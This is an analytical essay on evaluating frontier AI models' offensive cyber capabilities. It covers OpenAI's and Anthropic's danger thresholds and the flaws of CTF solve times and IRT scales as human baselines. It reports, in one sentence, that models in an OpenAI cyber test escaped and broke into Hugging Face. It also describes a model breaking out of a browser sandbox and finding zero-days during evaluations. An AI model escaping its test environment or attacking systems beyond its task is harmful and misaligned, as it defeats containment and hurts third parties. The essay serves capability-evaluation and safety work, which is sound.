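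### OpenAI's two cyber thresholds

OpenAI sets its High threshold at a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", by automating entire operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real attacks. A hardened system has extra protections that limit what an attacker can do, even after finding a flaw.

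There are also two ways for a model to reach Critical. The first is to produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many important hardened systems without human help. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and an exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a broad goal.

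OpenAI expects different harms at the two levels. A High model could upset the balance between attackers and defenders by making existing kinds of attack far more common. A Critical model could let a single person hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

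Neither threshold mentions how hard a task is for people, and a model could reach High without doing anything that skilled hackers find difficult. If it could carry out thousands of routine break-ins at once, cheaply and reliably, it would remove a bottleneck to scaling attacks. A scale based on the hardest problems a model can solve would not measure that ability.

OpenAI first assesses a model with automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. It can follow up with "deep dives", such as expert testing or studies by outside evaluators. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation. A contest score can therefore be a reason to examine a model more closely, but it isn't the threshold itself.

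Anthropic also describes outcomes, and for biological and chemical weapons it is more specific than OpenAI about who would use the model. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop new weapons of this kind. It concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, which could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

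Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is similarly concrete. The company's models would meet it if, for example, they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. But Anthropic also says it can't yet specify which tests will show whether a model has crossed its thresholds, and recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead.

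### Gates and ladders

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, shows most clearly why the user matters. It compares dangerous outcomes to gates, each marking the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The actor climbs towards the gate on a ladder made of money, expertise, staff, access and tools. Most actors start partway up, and AI may supply some of the missing rungs. A higher gate is harder to reach, but the harm behind it is not necessarily worse.

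On this view, an ability is dangerous if it "materially weakens a constraint" on a realistic route to harm. The danger is significant if the ability lets more people cause the harm, or makes the harm much faster, larger, more reliable or easier to conceal.

A model's contest score doesn't measure how much the model would help a particular attacker. Suppose a model is excellent at writing exploits but poor at staying hidden inside a network. A criminal gang that knows how to extort its victims but has to buy its exploits would gain a great deal. A novice would gain less, because they wouldn't know what to do after breaking in. An intelligence agency with its own exploit writers would mostly gain speed.

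CSIS therefore wants evaluators to state the harm, the actor, what the actor already has, which constraint the model weakens, and which obstacles remain, and to ask whether the same ability helps defenders. A contest score can help with one part of this, which is judging whether the model has a technical skill that the actor lacks.

The drawback is that there are many gates, one for each combination of actor and harm, and evaluators rarely know exactly what a criminal gang can already do. Yet a developer has to make a single decision about whether to release a model. OpenAI's Critical threshold partly avoids this problem by requiring the model to work without human help. A model that supplies nearly everything an attacker needs is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, and could even be the actor itself, so the developer needs to know much less about the user. The account is more useful at the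 High threshold, where the model may supply only part of what an attacker needs.

### What contest scores did in OpenAI's decisions

Between late 2025 and September 2026, when OpenAI also had more realistic tests, it used contest results as a reason to prepare, which is roughly the role Magic gave them in its policy. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), its contest scores rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025, which led the company to plan as though each new model could reach High. But it didn't treat GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which scored 76%, as High. It later explained that every model up to then had fallen short on at least one of its tests.

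In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that all of them required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid discovery. OpenAI tested exploit-finding with professional-level contest problems, end-to-end attacks with a cyber range (a simulated network), and consistency with CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications.

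GPT-5.3-Codex did no better on the contest problems than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had not treated as High. OpenAI said the predecessor fell short because it lacked consistency. But the two models scored 90% and 87% on CVE-Bench, a difference of about three attempts out of 102. The clearest improvement was on the cyber range, where the share of scenarios completed rose from 53% to 80%.

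OpenAI described passing all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was at that level, but applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule that out. Failing the contest problems would therefore have been a reason to rate a model below High, but a model that passed would still have to be judged on the other tests.

OpenAI says it gives contest problems this limited role because they test only "pre-scripted attack paths and isolated technical skills". In a typical contest problem, the organisers hand the player a program and tell them to take it apart. In one of OpenAI's range scenarios, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of it, take it apart and then attack the server.

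The contest score also measured peak ability, because OpenAI counted a problem as solved if the model succeeded in any of 12 attempts. A model with a 20% chance per attempt would pass about 93% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.2)¹² ≈ 0.93

A realistic test doesn't by itself show whether a model would succeed in a real operation. In its cyber range tests, OpenAI counted a single success in 16 attempts as a pass, but a real attacker who needed that many tries might well set off an alarm.

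By July most of the old contest problems had become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a new set of 63, which the company chose because GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved them. Its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 96.7%. OpenAI nevertheless rated Sol High rather than Critical, mainly because of a test called VulnLMP, in which Sol spent days looking for flaws in widely used, hardened software, including browsers. Sol found promising flaws and got partway to exploiting some of them, but never produced a complete working attack.

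OpenAI thought Sol's main weakness was judging which leads deserved more work. Contests test this much less, because the organisers guarantee that every problem has a solution. Sol could therefore get a near-perfect contest score and still fail at what the Critical threshold describes.

The contest problems were still useful for ranking models. OpenAI applied the same ruling to two smaller models, Terra and Luna, partly because they had scored below Sol on the contest set. If the strongest model in a family can't do something, it's reasonable to assume that weaker models with similar training can't either. A model-only scale is also good enough for this kind of comparison.

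OpenAI next had to decide how to classify Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments, it could not rule out a Critical designation. It paused any work with Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements, and confirmed the designation on 1 September.

The evidence OpenAI published for that designation did not include contest scores. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had retired its contest set and CVE-Bench because models were scoring too close to the maximum. Sol had already come within 3.3 percentage points of the maximum on the contest set, so the set could not have shown how much better Astra was.

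The evidence that best matched the wording of the threshold came from attacks on real software. OpenAI's experts supervised the attacks for safety but gave Astra no ideas or expert knowledge. Astra had the source code, web access and standard research tools. After 29 hours it broke into a browser and escaped the sandbox meant to confine such attacks. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the released product's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and, within 12 hours, used one to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

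OpenAI also relied on automated tests of exploit-writing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine. Some of that score may reflect memorization. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one from 2024, and used that instead. OpenAI then built a version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better than Sol on these too. During the test, it also found two zero-days and used them in an attack.

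Evaluators can keep the flags used in contests, which make success easy to check, and replace the puzzles with real software. OpenAI's new Sandbox Bench hides flags behind software similar to what the company uses internally, and all but one of the 22 flaws in that software were previously unknown. Astra captured 10 of the flags and Sol captured one. But nobody had publicly reported the new flaws, so there are no human solve times to compare the results with.

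### Expensive tests and small numbers

Supporters of contest data can object, with some justification, that realistic tests are costly and too few, and that their results are hard to compare over time.

Astra's browser attack took 41 hours, with up to 64 AI agents working at once and experts supervising. Afterwards, someone had to report the flaws to the software's maker. OpenAI withheld the names of the products to protect their users, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Realistic testing can also be dangerous. In July 2026, models in one of OpenAI's cyber tests escaped and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Contest problems are much cheaper and safer, and anyone can check the results on public ones.

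The small number of tests matters most for the word "many" in the Critical threshold. OpenAI describes two successful attacks by Astra on real targets but doesn't say how many it tried. Even if it tried only two, a model able to break into 22% of such targets would succeed at both about 5% of the time. Astra failed all seven of the hardest challenges set by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, but a model able to solve 35% of such challenges would also fail all seven about 5% of the time. Neither result settles whether Astra can break into "many" hardened systems.

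A success is far more informative than a failure. Nobody breaks into the official release of a major browser by luck, so one working attack shows that the model has the ability. A model that fails may only have needed more time or better tools, and OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. So the evidence that Astra could build such attacks was stronger than the evidence in July that Sol couldn't. This is a problem for regulators who have to approve models before release, because realistic tests are better at confirming a danger than at ruling one out.

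Comparisons over time are also unreliable. In July, OpenAI reported that Sol had solved 19 of 197 challenges, or about 10%, on Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark. In September, Sol's reported result was 34 of 226, or about 15%. Comparing Astra's September result, 86 of 226, with Sol's July result would suggest that Astra's success rate was about four times Sol's, when on the September figures it was about two and a half times Sol's.

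This objection also applies to contest scores. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 76% and Sol's 96.7% come from different sets of problems, so the 20-point difference doesn't measure progress. Any test that models master has to be replaced with a harder one, whether it consists of puzzles or real software. The best remedy is to run the previous model on the new tests, as OpenAI and Irregular did with Sol. This allows a fair comparison between successive models at a reasonable cost, but it doesn't create a single scale from 2025 to 2030.

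### What counts as a hardened target

The most serious objection is that the thresholds depend on the word "hardened", which nobody has defined precisely. High refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and Critical to "hardened" ones, with nothing to show where one ends and the other begins. In December 2025, OpenAI described High differently, as the ability to carry out zero-day attacks on "well-defended systems" or to give meaningful help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial sites. A model that could help human attackers with such an intrusion, but not automate one, would meet the December description but might not meet the original.

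The vagueness affected the evidence on Astra. OpenAI reported successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, whereas Irregular observed no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. Both statements can be true if the two organisations used different standards for what counts as hardened. OpenAI's experts also didn't realise until after Astra's first success that the browser build lacked some protections, so even people running the test can misjudge how hardened a target is.

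Evaluators could solve much of this by naming the target instead of describing it. "The current official release of this browser, with its default settings" is a clear standard, and Astra eventually met it. The test would get harder each year as the software's makers fixed flaws and added protections. That may be an advantage for a danger threshold, because attackers also face the current version. If defenders improved quickly enough, a model rated Critical in 2026 might no longer qualify in 2028.

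A list of named targets still wouldn't show which targets are harder, or how many count as "many". For that, evaluators need a measure of how hard real systems are to break into, and human effort is an obvious candidate. Software companies already pay bounties to people who report flaws. OpenAI notes that the bounties for the V8 flaws in one of its benchmarks, SEC-Bench Pro, total seven figures. Bounties are an imperfect measure of difficulty, since their size may reflect how harmful a flaw is as well as how hard it is to find.

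People who want realistic tests may still need a difficulty scale based on human performance, but they can't simply take it from contest records. Contest organisers build targets that they expect some team to break before time runs out, whereas a browser maker tries to build software that nobody can break.

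## What contest records say about human difficulty

Every contest-based threshold depends on contest records showing how hard the contest problems are for people, even if the records can't show how hard it is to break into a browser. It isn't obvious that they do, because a solve time also reflects how many teams took part, what else they were working on and, in recent years, how much of the work they gave to AI.

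### Where *Cybench* gets its times

*Cybench* is a useful source because it explains how Zhang and colleagues arrived at the first solve times of its 40 problems. The problems come from four contests, the smallest with about 500 teams and the largest with 4,493.

| Contest | Problems | Teams | Source of the first solve times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box | 17 | 4,493 | Fastest of the eight teams that solved everything |
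| SekaiCTF | 12 | 981 | Automatic announcements, counted from each problem's release |
| Glacier | 9 | 831 | Automatic announcements, counted from the start of the contest |
| HKCert | 2 | Over 500 | Estimates based on the organisers' messages |

For the Hack The Box contest, Zhang and colleagues could see when a team solved a problem, but not which team solved it first. They took the eight teams that solved everything, copied their times by hand and kept the fastest for each problem. One of the other 4,485 teams may have been faster, so these 17 times are upper limits on the first solve times.

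The solve time for the Hong Kong login problem, which players solve by sending "true" in place of a code, is partly a guess. The organisers announced 4 hours and 52 minutes into the contest that four teams had solved it. They had labelled the problem easy and had released a second batch of problems at the four-hour mark, without saying which ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore assumed that it was in the second batch and gave it a time of 52 minutes. If it was available from the start, the true time could be more than five times as long.

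They still prefer times to points, because organisers set points before anyone has played. Points are also hard to compare between contests. Zhang and colleagues judge that a problem with the top difficulty rating in a set of university contests is about as hard as a *Cybench* problem that took the first team to solve it 45 minutes. Organisers can also miss a shortcut. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) describe a 400-point problem from a contest on industrial systems that their AI agent, CAI, solved in less than seven minutes. The agent found the flag by searching the file for readable text containing the word "flag".

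First solve times predicted which problems were hard for the models of 2024. Without hints, at least one model solved 73% of the *Cybench* problems with a first solve time of up to 11 minutes, and no model solved any problem with a longer time. So the times seem to put problems in roughly the right order of difficulty, but they are a poor measure of human effort.

### The fastest of thousands

A first solve time is a minimum, and the minimum of a large group is lower than that of a small one. Suppose that all teams start a problem at the same moment, work on nothing else and don't help one another. If F(t) is the share of teams that would solve the problem within time t, the chance that none of n teams has solved it by then is

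P(no solve by t) = (1 − F(t))ⁿ

The median first solve time is the t at which this chance falls to one half. With 500 teams, that happens when F(t) is about 0.14%, so only about one team in 720 would beat the time on record.

Suppose that solve times are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, with a median of four hours and a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithm. About two thirds of teams then take between an hour and a half and 11 hours. The median first solve time is about 12 minutes with 500 teams and 6.5 minutes with 4,493. By this measure, the problem looks almost twice as hard in the smaller contest, although the problem is the same and the teams in the larger contest are no better. Both times are far below the four hours that a typical team needs.

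The spread of solve times matters even more than the size of the field. For a problem with the same four-hour median, the formula gives:

| Log standard deviation | First solve with 500 teams | First solve with 4,493 teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 1 | 12 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| 1.5 | 2.7 minutes | 1.1 minutes |

Solve times probably vary more on a problem with one clever trick, which some people spot at once and others never do, than on a problem that mostly needs patient work. The trick problem could therefore have a much shorter first solve time even if the typical team found both equally hard. Converting a first solve time into a typical time requires knowing how much solve times vary, and first-solve records don't include that.

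There is a little evidence that a log standard deviation of about 1 is realistic. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) gives average times for people of mixed skill on five contest problems. On one of them the mean was 2.29 hours and the standard deviation 3.1 hours. If the times are log-normal, the log standard deviation is

σ = √ln(1 + (s/m)²)

where m is the mean and s is the ordinary standard deviation. That gives about 1.0 for this problem. Three of the others come out between 0.8 and 1.0, and the fifth at about 0.5. Some of the skill groups in the study contained only one person, so these are rough figures.

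The formula exaggerates in some respects. Nobody can solve a problem before reading it, so real solve times have a minimum that the log-normal curve lacks. The effective field is also smaller than the official one, because many teams register and then do nothing. Petrov and Volkov report that only 3,994 of the 8,129 human teams at Cyber Apocalypse in 2025 solved anything. But this correction is small. In the example, cutting the field from 500 teams to 250 raises the median first solve time only from 12 minutes to 15.

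### Teamwork and working order

First solve times overstate a problem's difficulty when teams wait to start it. If a problem takes a strong team 20 minutes but every strong team starts it six hours into the contest, its first solve time will be 6 hours and 20 minutes. The hardest *Cybench* problem was first solved after 24 hours and 54 minutes, and the team that solved it probably spent some of that time sleeping or working on other problems.

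The 17 Hack The Box times are especially vulnerable to this, because they depend on the order in which only eight teams worked on the problems. SekaiCTF released its problems in several waves, which limits the queue somewhat because teams had fewer new problems to work on at once.

Teamwork can distort the times in either direction. If five people spend an hour on a problem together, the record shows one hour for five hours of work. If they take a problem each, the record shows one person's time, and the team also finishes the set sooner. In Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), an account of that year's contest between AI agents and people, many of the top teams had five members, but a team of two came second out of 403. So even an analyst who knew the size of every team couldn't just multiply hours by people.

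Hack The Box reports median solve times, which don't depend on the single fastest solver as minimum times do. They also exclude the time before a participant gets to a problem, because each participant's clock starts only when they open it. But the medians include only participants who solved the problem, and on hard problems those are the strongest participants.

Suppose a contest lasts 48 hours, the typical team would need 100 hours to solve one of its problems, and the log standard deviation is again 1. Only about 23% of teams would finish in time, and their median time would be about 30 hours, so the record would make the problem look less than a third as hard as it is. Easy problems don't have this error because nearly everyone finishes them. Times based on successful attempts therefore understate the differences between the hardest problems, which are the ones that matter most for danger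 thresholds. METR's times for software tasks have the same weakness, because METR averaged only the successful attempts.

### Contest times and expert times

These distortions affect published results. Peters concedes that the speed of the fastest teams could explain much of the tenfold gap between METR's horizon for software and the hacking horizon in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025). In the example with 500 teams, the typical team takes 20 times as long as the fastest one, which is more than the tenfold bias needed to close the gap. Still, the gap may not be entirely an illusion. Waiting and working order bias the times in the opposite direction, and Peters allowed each model only 25 commands on the harder problems, which may have held the models back.

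Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, planned to pay a security expert for time estimates and reconcile them with first solve times where those existed. Lyptus Research's 2026 study used estimates based on professionals. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary of that study, lists times for *Cybench* problems from 37 minutes to 6.3 hours, a much narrower range than the contest times, which run from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

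The easiest problem on the expert scale takes about 19 times as long as the easiest on the contest scale, while the hardest takes only a quarter as long as the hardest on the contest scale. We would expect this if short first solve times mainly reflect very fast teams and long ones mainly reflect waiting. Alternatively, the experts' range may be too narrow, because people who estimate times tend to avoid extreme answers. Lyptus may also have left out some of the problems. The figures come from a third-party summary, so they need checking against the study itself.

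If the expert times are closer to the truth, contest times distort the pace of progress as well as its level. The hardest *Cybench* problem takes 747 times as long as the easiest on the contest scale, but only about 10 times as long on the expert scale. If the logarithms of the two sets of times are linearly related, which is a very crude assumption, a problem with twice the contest time needs only about 27% more expert time. A model whose horizon doubled in contest time would then have improved much less than it seemed to.

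There are now at least three sets of human times for the same 40 problems, including one that *BRIDGE* had a language model estimate. The choice of set can affect risk estimates as well as time horizons. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) uses *Cybench* performance as one indicator for estimating how much AI raises the risk of particular attacks.

### Ratings and medals

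Programming contests keep a better kind of record. Codeforces, the largest programming-contest site, rates problems on the same scale as players. If a player has rating r and a problem has rating d, the chance that the player solves it during the contest is roughly

P = 1/(1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

This rating scale is already an IRT scale. It uses the two-parameter formula with the same slope for every problem and different units. One logit is 400/ln 10, or about 174 points, so a player rated 1,900 has a 50% chance of solving a problem rated 1,900, about 73% for one rated 174 points lower, and about 91% for one rated 1,500.

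A problem's rating has two advantages over its first solve time. It uses the results of everyone in the contest, including those who failed, so it doesn't depend on one brilliant team. It also accounts for how strong the entrants were. If 30% of a weak field solves one problem and 30% of a strong field solves another, the second problem gets the higher rating.

Hacking contests could publish similar ratings, because their organisers already log which teams solved which problems. But in most logs, a team that never opened a problem looks the same as one that tried for ten hours and gave up. The order in which teams worked on problems would therefore bias the ratings, and a dull problem that few teams tried would look hard. Organisers who record downloads, as Hack The Box does, could rate each problem using only the teams that downloaded it.

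A Codeforces contest usually lasts two or three hours, so ratings depend partly on speed, and a problem that nearly everyone could solve in a week may have a very high rating. Ratings are also relative. If all players improved by the same amount, their ratings would stay the same, although a player rated 1,900 could solve harder problems than before. A threshold of "2,400 on Codeforces" could therefore represent a different level of ability in 2030 than in 2020, unless the regulator named the problems.

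Kaggle's medals are a much cruder measure. A Kaggle contest sets a single data-science problem, usually for weeks or months, and ranks teams by how well their models predict hidden data. Gold goes to the top ten teams in a field of 100 (10%) and the top 20 in a field of 5,000 (0.4%). If the two fields were equally strong and ability followed a bell curve, the last gold medallist would be about 1.3 standard deviations above the average in the small contest and about 2.7 in the large one.

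A medal is also weak evidence of how hard the problem was, because somebody wins gold even if the task is easy. The difference in accuracy between gold and bronze may also be tiny. An evaluator can say that a model's score would have won a medal in a given contest, but adding up medals across contests mixes very different achievements.

### Who enters

All of these scales describe the people who chose to take part. Petrov and Volkov say entrants in the two contests they studied ranged from casual players to professionals. Some of the fastest were very experienced. When Petrov and Volkov asked how human teams had kept pace with the AI agents, the players said they already knew the standard techniques, and one had spent years on internationally ranked teams.

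Student contests, by contrast, can attract many beginners. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 of the 95 people at a contest on a university campus. Thirty-four were undergraduates, 17 had never played before and only three counted as experts. Yet the researchers had set problems slightly harder than those of a typical university contest, with a few close to the level of DEF CON, one of the hardest contests in the world. A low solve rate at such an event might only show that the entrants were inexperienced.

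The choice of humans can change the result as much as the choice of model. In the NeuroGrid contest, 958 human teams and 120 teams using AI agents tried the same 36 problems. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams overall, but 1.69 times among the top 5%. The best human team solved more problems than any AI team.

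Danger thresholds refer to people such as a moderately skilled attacker or a specialist exploit writer. These people differ from the typical contest entrant, who is often a hobbyist or a student, and from the first team to solve a problem, which is often among the best in the world at contests. A contest record could still be useful if organisers asked entrants about their jobs and experience, as Tang and colleagues did, and published times for each group. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, for example, beginners averaged three hours on one problem and experts 37 minutes, although these averages rest on few people.

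### AI on the scoreboard

Contest solve times show how hard a problem is for people only if people solved it. In March 2025, at the contest between AI agents and people, the agent CAI solved one problem four minutes before the first human team. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, whose company makes CAI, entered it in four more contests that year. One of these, on industrial systems, had more than 1,200 teams, and CAI was the first to reach 10,000 points, about ten minutes ahead of the fastest human team. It was in first place after seven hours, stopped halfway through the contest, and finished sixth.

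Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that contests of this type are "a solved game" for good AI agents. This is a vendor's description of its own product, and the results are more mixed. CAI's outright win came at NeuroGrid, where they count only the AI teams. The pattern of a fast start and slower finish matters because first solve times are set early. A single AI entrant can set the first solve time on dozens of easy problems even if human teams overtake it by the end.

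Analysts can remove openly competing AI teams from contest records, but not AI help that players don't disclose. The best attempt to measure the effect of that help is Security Boulevard's *The Death of the CTF*, which covers 423 practice targets, or "machines", that Hack The Box released as races between March 2017 and October 2025. The time until the first player took full control fell by about 16% a year. At every level of difficulty, players took control of machines released since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 faster than they had with earlier ones.

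| Hack The Box's label | Median before November 2022 | Median since | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 55 minutes | 29 minutes | −47% |
| Medium | 106 minutes | 73 minutes | −32% |
| Hard | 4.4 hours | 3.2 hours | −27% |
| Insane | 15.4 hours | 5.0 hours | −67% |

Security Boulevard concedes that the data can't show what caused the fall, but argues that AI fits the pattern best. The table is weaker evidence for that than it looks. The midpoints of the two periods are about 4.3 years apart, and a steady decline at Security Boulevard's exact figure of 16.5% a year would produce a drop of about 54% over that time. Only the median for Insane machines fell by more, and there were just 15 of those machines after November 2022. So the medians are compatible with a trend that began years before ChatGPT and never sped up.

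Security Boulevard's case against other causes also has gaps. It argues that if more players were joining, times would fall equally at all levels. But under the formula for the fastest team, a larger field reduces the first solve time more when solve times are more spread out. Doubling a field of 500 cuts the first solve time by about 19% if the log standard deviation is 1, and by about 34% if it is 2. If the hardest machines have the widest spread, growth in the field would reduce their first solve times the most.

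But growth probably doesn't explain the whole fall. If the log standard deviation is 1, the field would have had to grow more than a hundredfold over the period to produce a fall of 16.5% a year. If it is 2, growth of about 14-fold would be enough, which is conceivable for a new platform. Better tools and a growing stock of published solutions probably also helped.

Security Boulevard also argues that players have become faster mainly in the second stage of an attack, after they have a foothold on the machine, whereas published solutions should mostly help with the first. The second stage did speed up more at the harder levels. On Hard machines, the time to a foothold hardly changed, while the second stage became about 41% shorter. On Easy machines, the first stage sped up more, with the time to a foothold falling by 41% and the second stage by 27%.

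Players' accounts are more convincing, partly because they describe a mechanism. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), written by someone who played for one of the world's top ten teams until the end of 2025, describes Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.5 that November as the turning point. Teams began running one AI agent per problem for the first hour and only then looking at what was left. Rules against AI are almost impossible to enforce online, and some leading teams have stopped playing or play with far fewer people.

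If this is right, Security Boulevard's data end just before the largest change. AI would also affect solve times for problems it can't solve. Once agents clear the easy and medium problems in an hour, people can start on the hard ones much earlier, so the first solve times for hard problems fall even if humans do all the work. When strong human teams leave, the remaining human times come from weaker players and are longer. An analyst with only the scoreboard couldn't separate these effects.

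One player's essay can't show how common this is, but two studies found that AI can change who solves which problems. At the campus contest, Tang and colleagues gave participants an AI assistant and recorded 2,299 messages. Many teams meant to work alongside the assistant but ended up handing it whole problems. Eight of the ten highest scorers had played in at most two contests before, including four who had played in none, though seven of the eight rated their own security knowledge as at least intermediate. An agent working alone would have come second, for $96 in fees. In RAND's study, novices needed AI agents to solve the harder problems.

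As AI gets better at helping people solve problems faster, models measured in human time appear less capable. If AI help cuts the recorded human time for a problem from 15 hours to 5, a model that solves it gets credit for a five-hour task instead of a 15-hour one. The difference is about 1.6 doublings, or eight months of progress if time horizons double every five months.

### Old records or new ones

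An evaluator could avoid this by taking human times only from contests held before AI affected the results, and treating those times as a permanent standard. Later contests can't change what people did in 2021, just as people getting stronger doesn't change the definition of the kilogram.

Models train on the published solutions to old contest problems. The clearest warning about this comes from a set of problems from New York University's annual contest. Its creators reported, according to Zhang and colleagues, that Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but scored zero on the 2023 finals, which took place after the model's training data ended. The 2023 problems may have been harder, and the result covers only one model and one contest, but a drop that large is hard to explain without some memorisation.

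When Zhang and colleagues tested the models of 2024 on *Cybench*, they could largely rule out that the models had seen the solutions in training. Apart from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data were more recent, nearly all the successes were on problems published after the model's training data ended. But the newest *Cybench* problems are from March 2024, so a current model could have seen all 40, along with their solutions. By November 2025, according to Peters, Claude Opus 4.5 was solving about 82% of a subset of them at the first attempt, though nobody can tell from that score how much was skill.

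Public contests are therefore a poor source of human solving times for testing current models. The trustworthy times come from problems old enough that the models may have seen them. Many people used AI in the contests with problems the models haven't seen, so those times are less reliable.

For a danger threshold, underestimating a model is worse than overestimating it. If a model has memorised solutions to old contests, it looks more capable than it is, and the developer may add safeguards too early. In newer contests, human times that AI has shortened make the model look less capable than it is, so the developer may add safeguards too late. A regulator who has to use public contests should therefore prefer old ones, at least as a trigger for closer testing. A score that might be mostly memory isn't good enough to justify holding a model back, which could cost the developer a great deal.

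Evaluators can reduce the memory problem by inspecting the log of what an agent did, to see whether it worked out an attack or gave the answer without deriving it. They can also use fresh problems. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes one benchmark, CTFusion, that tests models in live contests for this reason. The paper's own tests use flaws for which no specific solution was public. But someone still has to measure how long fresh problems take people who aren't using AI.

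The most reliable way to measure how long problems take people is to pay people to try unpublished ones under supervision. Contests can have thousands of teams, but a large sample doesn't help much if it measures the wrong thing. If the natural log of solve times has a standard deviation of 1, ten people who each finish a problem are enough to estimate its typical time to within a factor of about 1.9 either way, with 95% confidence. Three people would be enough to get within a factor of about three. The first solve time from 500 teams would be too short by a factor of 20.

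## Putting people and models on one scale

Good solve times show how hard a problem is for people, but not where a model ranks among them. To place the model, an evaluator needs one scale for problem difficulty, hacker ability and model ability. IRT could provide it, because the formula works the same way whoever takes the test. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) points out that exams and AI benchmarks both produce a table with a row for each test-taker and a column for each question, in which most cells are empty. But people and models usually appear in separate tables, and joining them requires assumptions that can't be fully checked against the data.

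### Why two separate fits can't be compared

Suppose one analyst fits the IRT formula to the human teams in a contest, another fits it to 30 AI models, and both get a difficulty of 1 for the same problem. The problem could still be harder for one group than the other, because each analyst had to choose a zero point and a unit.

The choice is unavoidable, for a reason set out by van der Linden and Barrett (2015), in *Linking Item Response Model Parameters*. Take any number v and any positive number u, and replace every ability θ with uθ + v, every difficulty b with ub + v, and every slope a with a/u. The predictions stay exactly the same:

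(a/u) × [(uθ + v) − (ub + v)] = a(θ − b)

More data wouldn't help, because every choice of u and v fits equally well. If each analyst sets the average ability of their own test-takers at 0 and the standard deviation at 1, a difficulty of 1 is one standard deviation above the average team in the human fit, but one standard deviation above the average model in the AI fit. Van der Linden and Barrett warn that using the same rule in both fits can easily give the false impression that it has the same effect in both.

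Linking means finding the u and v that convert one scale into the other. One way is to use test-takers who appear in both tables. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes doing this for AI benchmarks by splitting a benchmark into subsets, fitting each one separately, and lining up the scales using the models that took every subset. No test-taker is both a person and a model, so linking those two scales has to rely on the problems instead.

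### Linking through shared problems

An anchor item is a problem that both groups have tried and that the analyst assumes is equally hard for a person and a model of equal ability. The simplest way to use anchors is the mean-sigma method:

1. Fit the human results and note the difficulty of each shared problem.
2. Fit the AI results separately and note the difficulties of the same problems.
3. Calculate the mean, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, of each set of difficulties.
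4. Calculate the slope and intercept of the conversion:

 u = σ(b, people) / σ(b, models)

 v = μ(b, people) − u × μ(b, models)

5. Multiply each model's ability by u and add v.

For example, suppose four shared problems have difficulties of −1, 0, 1 and 2 in the AI fit and 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 in the human fit. The human difficulties are half as spread out, so u is 0.5. The means are 0.5 and 1.25, so v is 1.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. A model with an ability of 3 on the AI scale has an ability of 0.5 × 3 + 1 = 2.5 on the human scale. If the teams' abilities follow a bell curve, the model is better than about 99.4% of the teams.

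The method uses only the means and standard deviations, which is a serious weakness. If the human difficulties had been 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, the problems people found hardest would have been the ones models found easiest, but u and v would have been the same. The analyst would still have placed the model above 99.4% of teams, although the calculation would have been worthless. Before trusting the conversion, an analyst should plot the two sets of difficulties against each other and look for problems far from the line.

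Even a perfect line can't show whether every problem is harder for models by the same amount, because such a difference would appear in the AI fit as lower ability for all the models. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), which compares human and AI answers to survey questions, has the same limit because it sets the average difficulty at zero when it estimates difficulty from the AI answers. It can show which questions are relatively harder for AI, but not whether all of them are. "As able as the top 1% of teams" is therefore shorthand for "as successful as the top 1% of teams on these problems".

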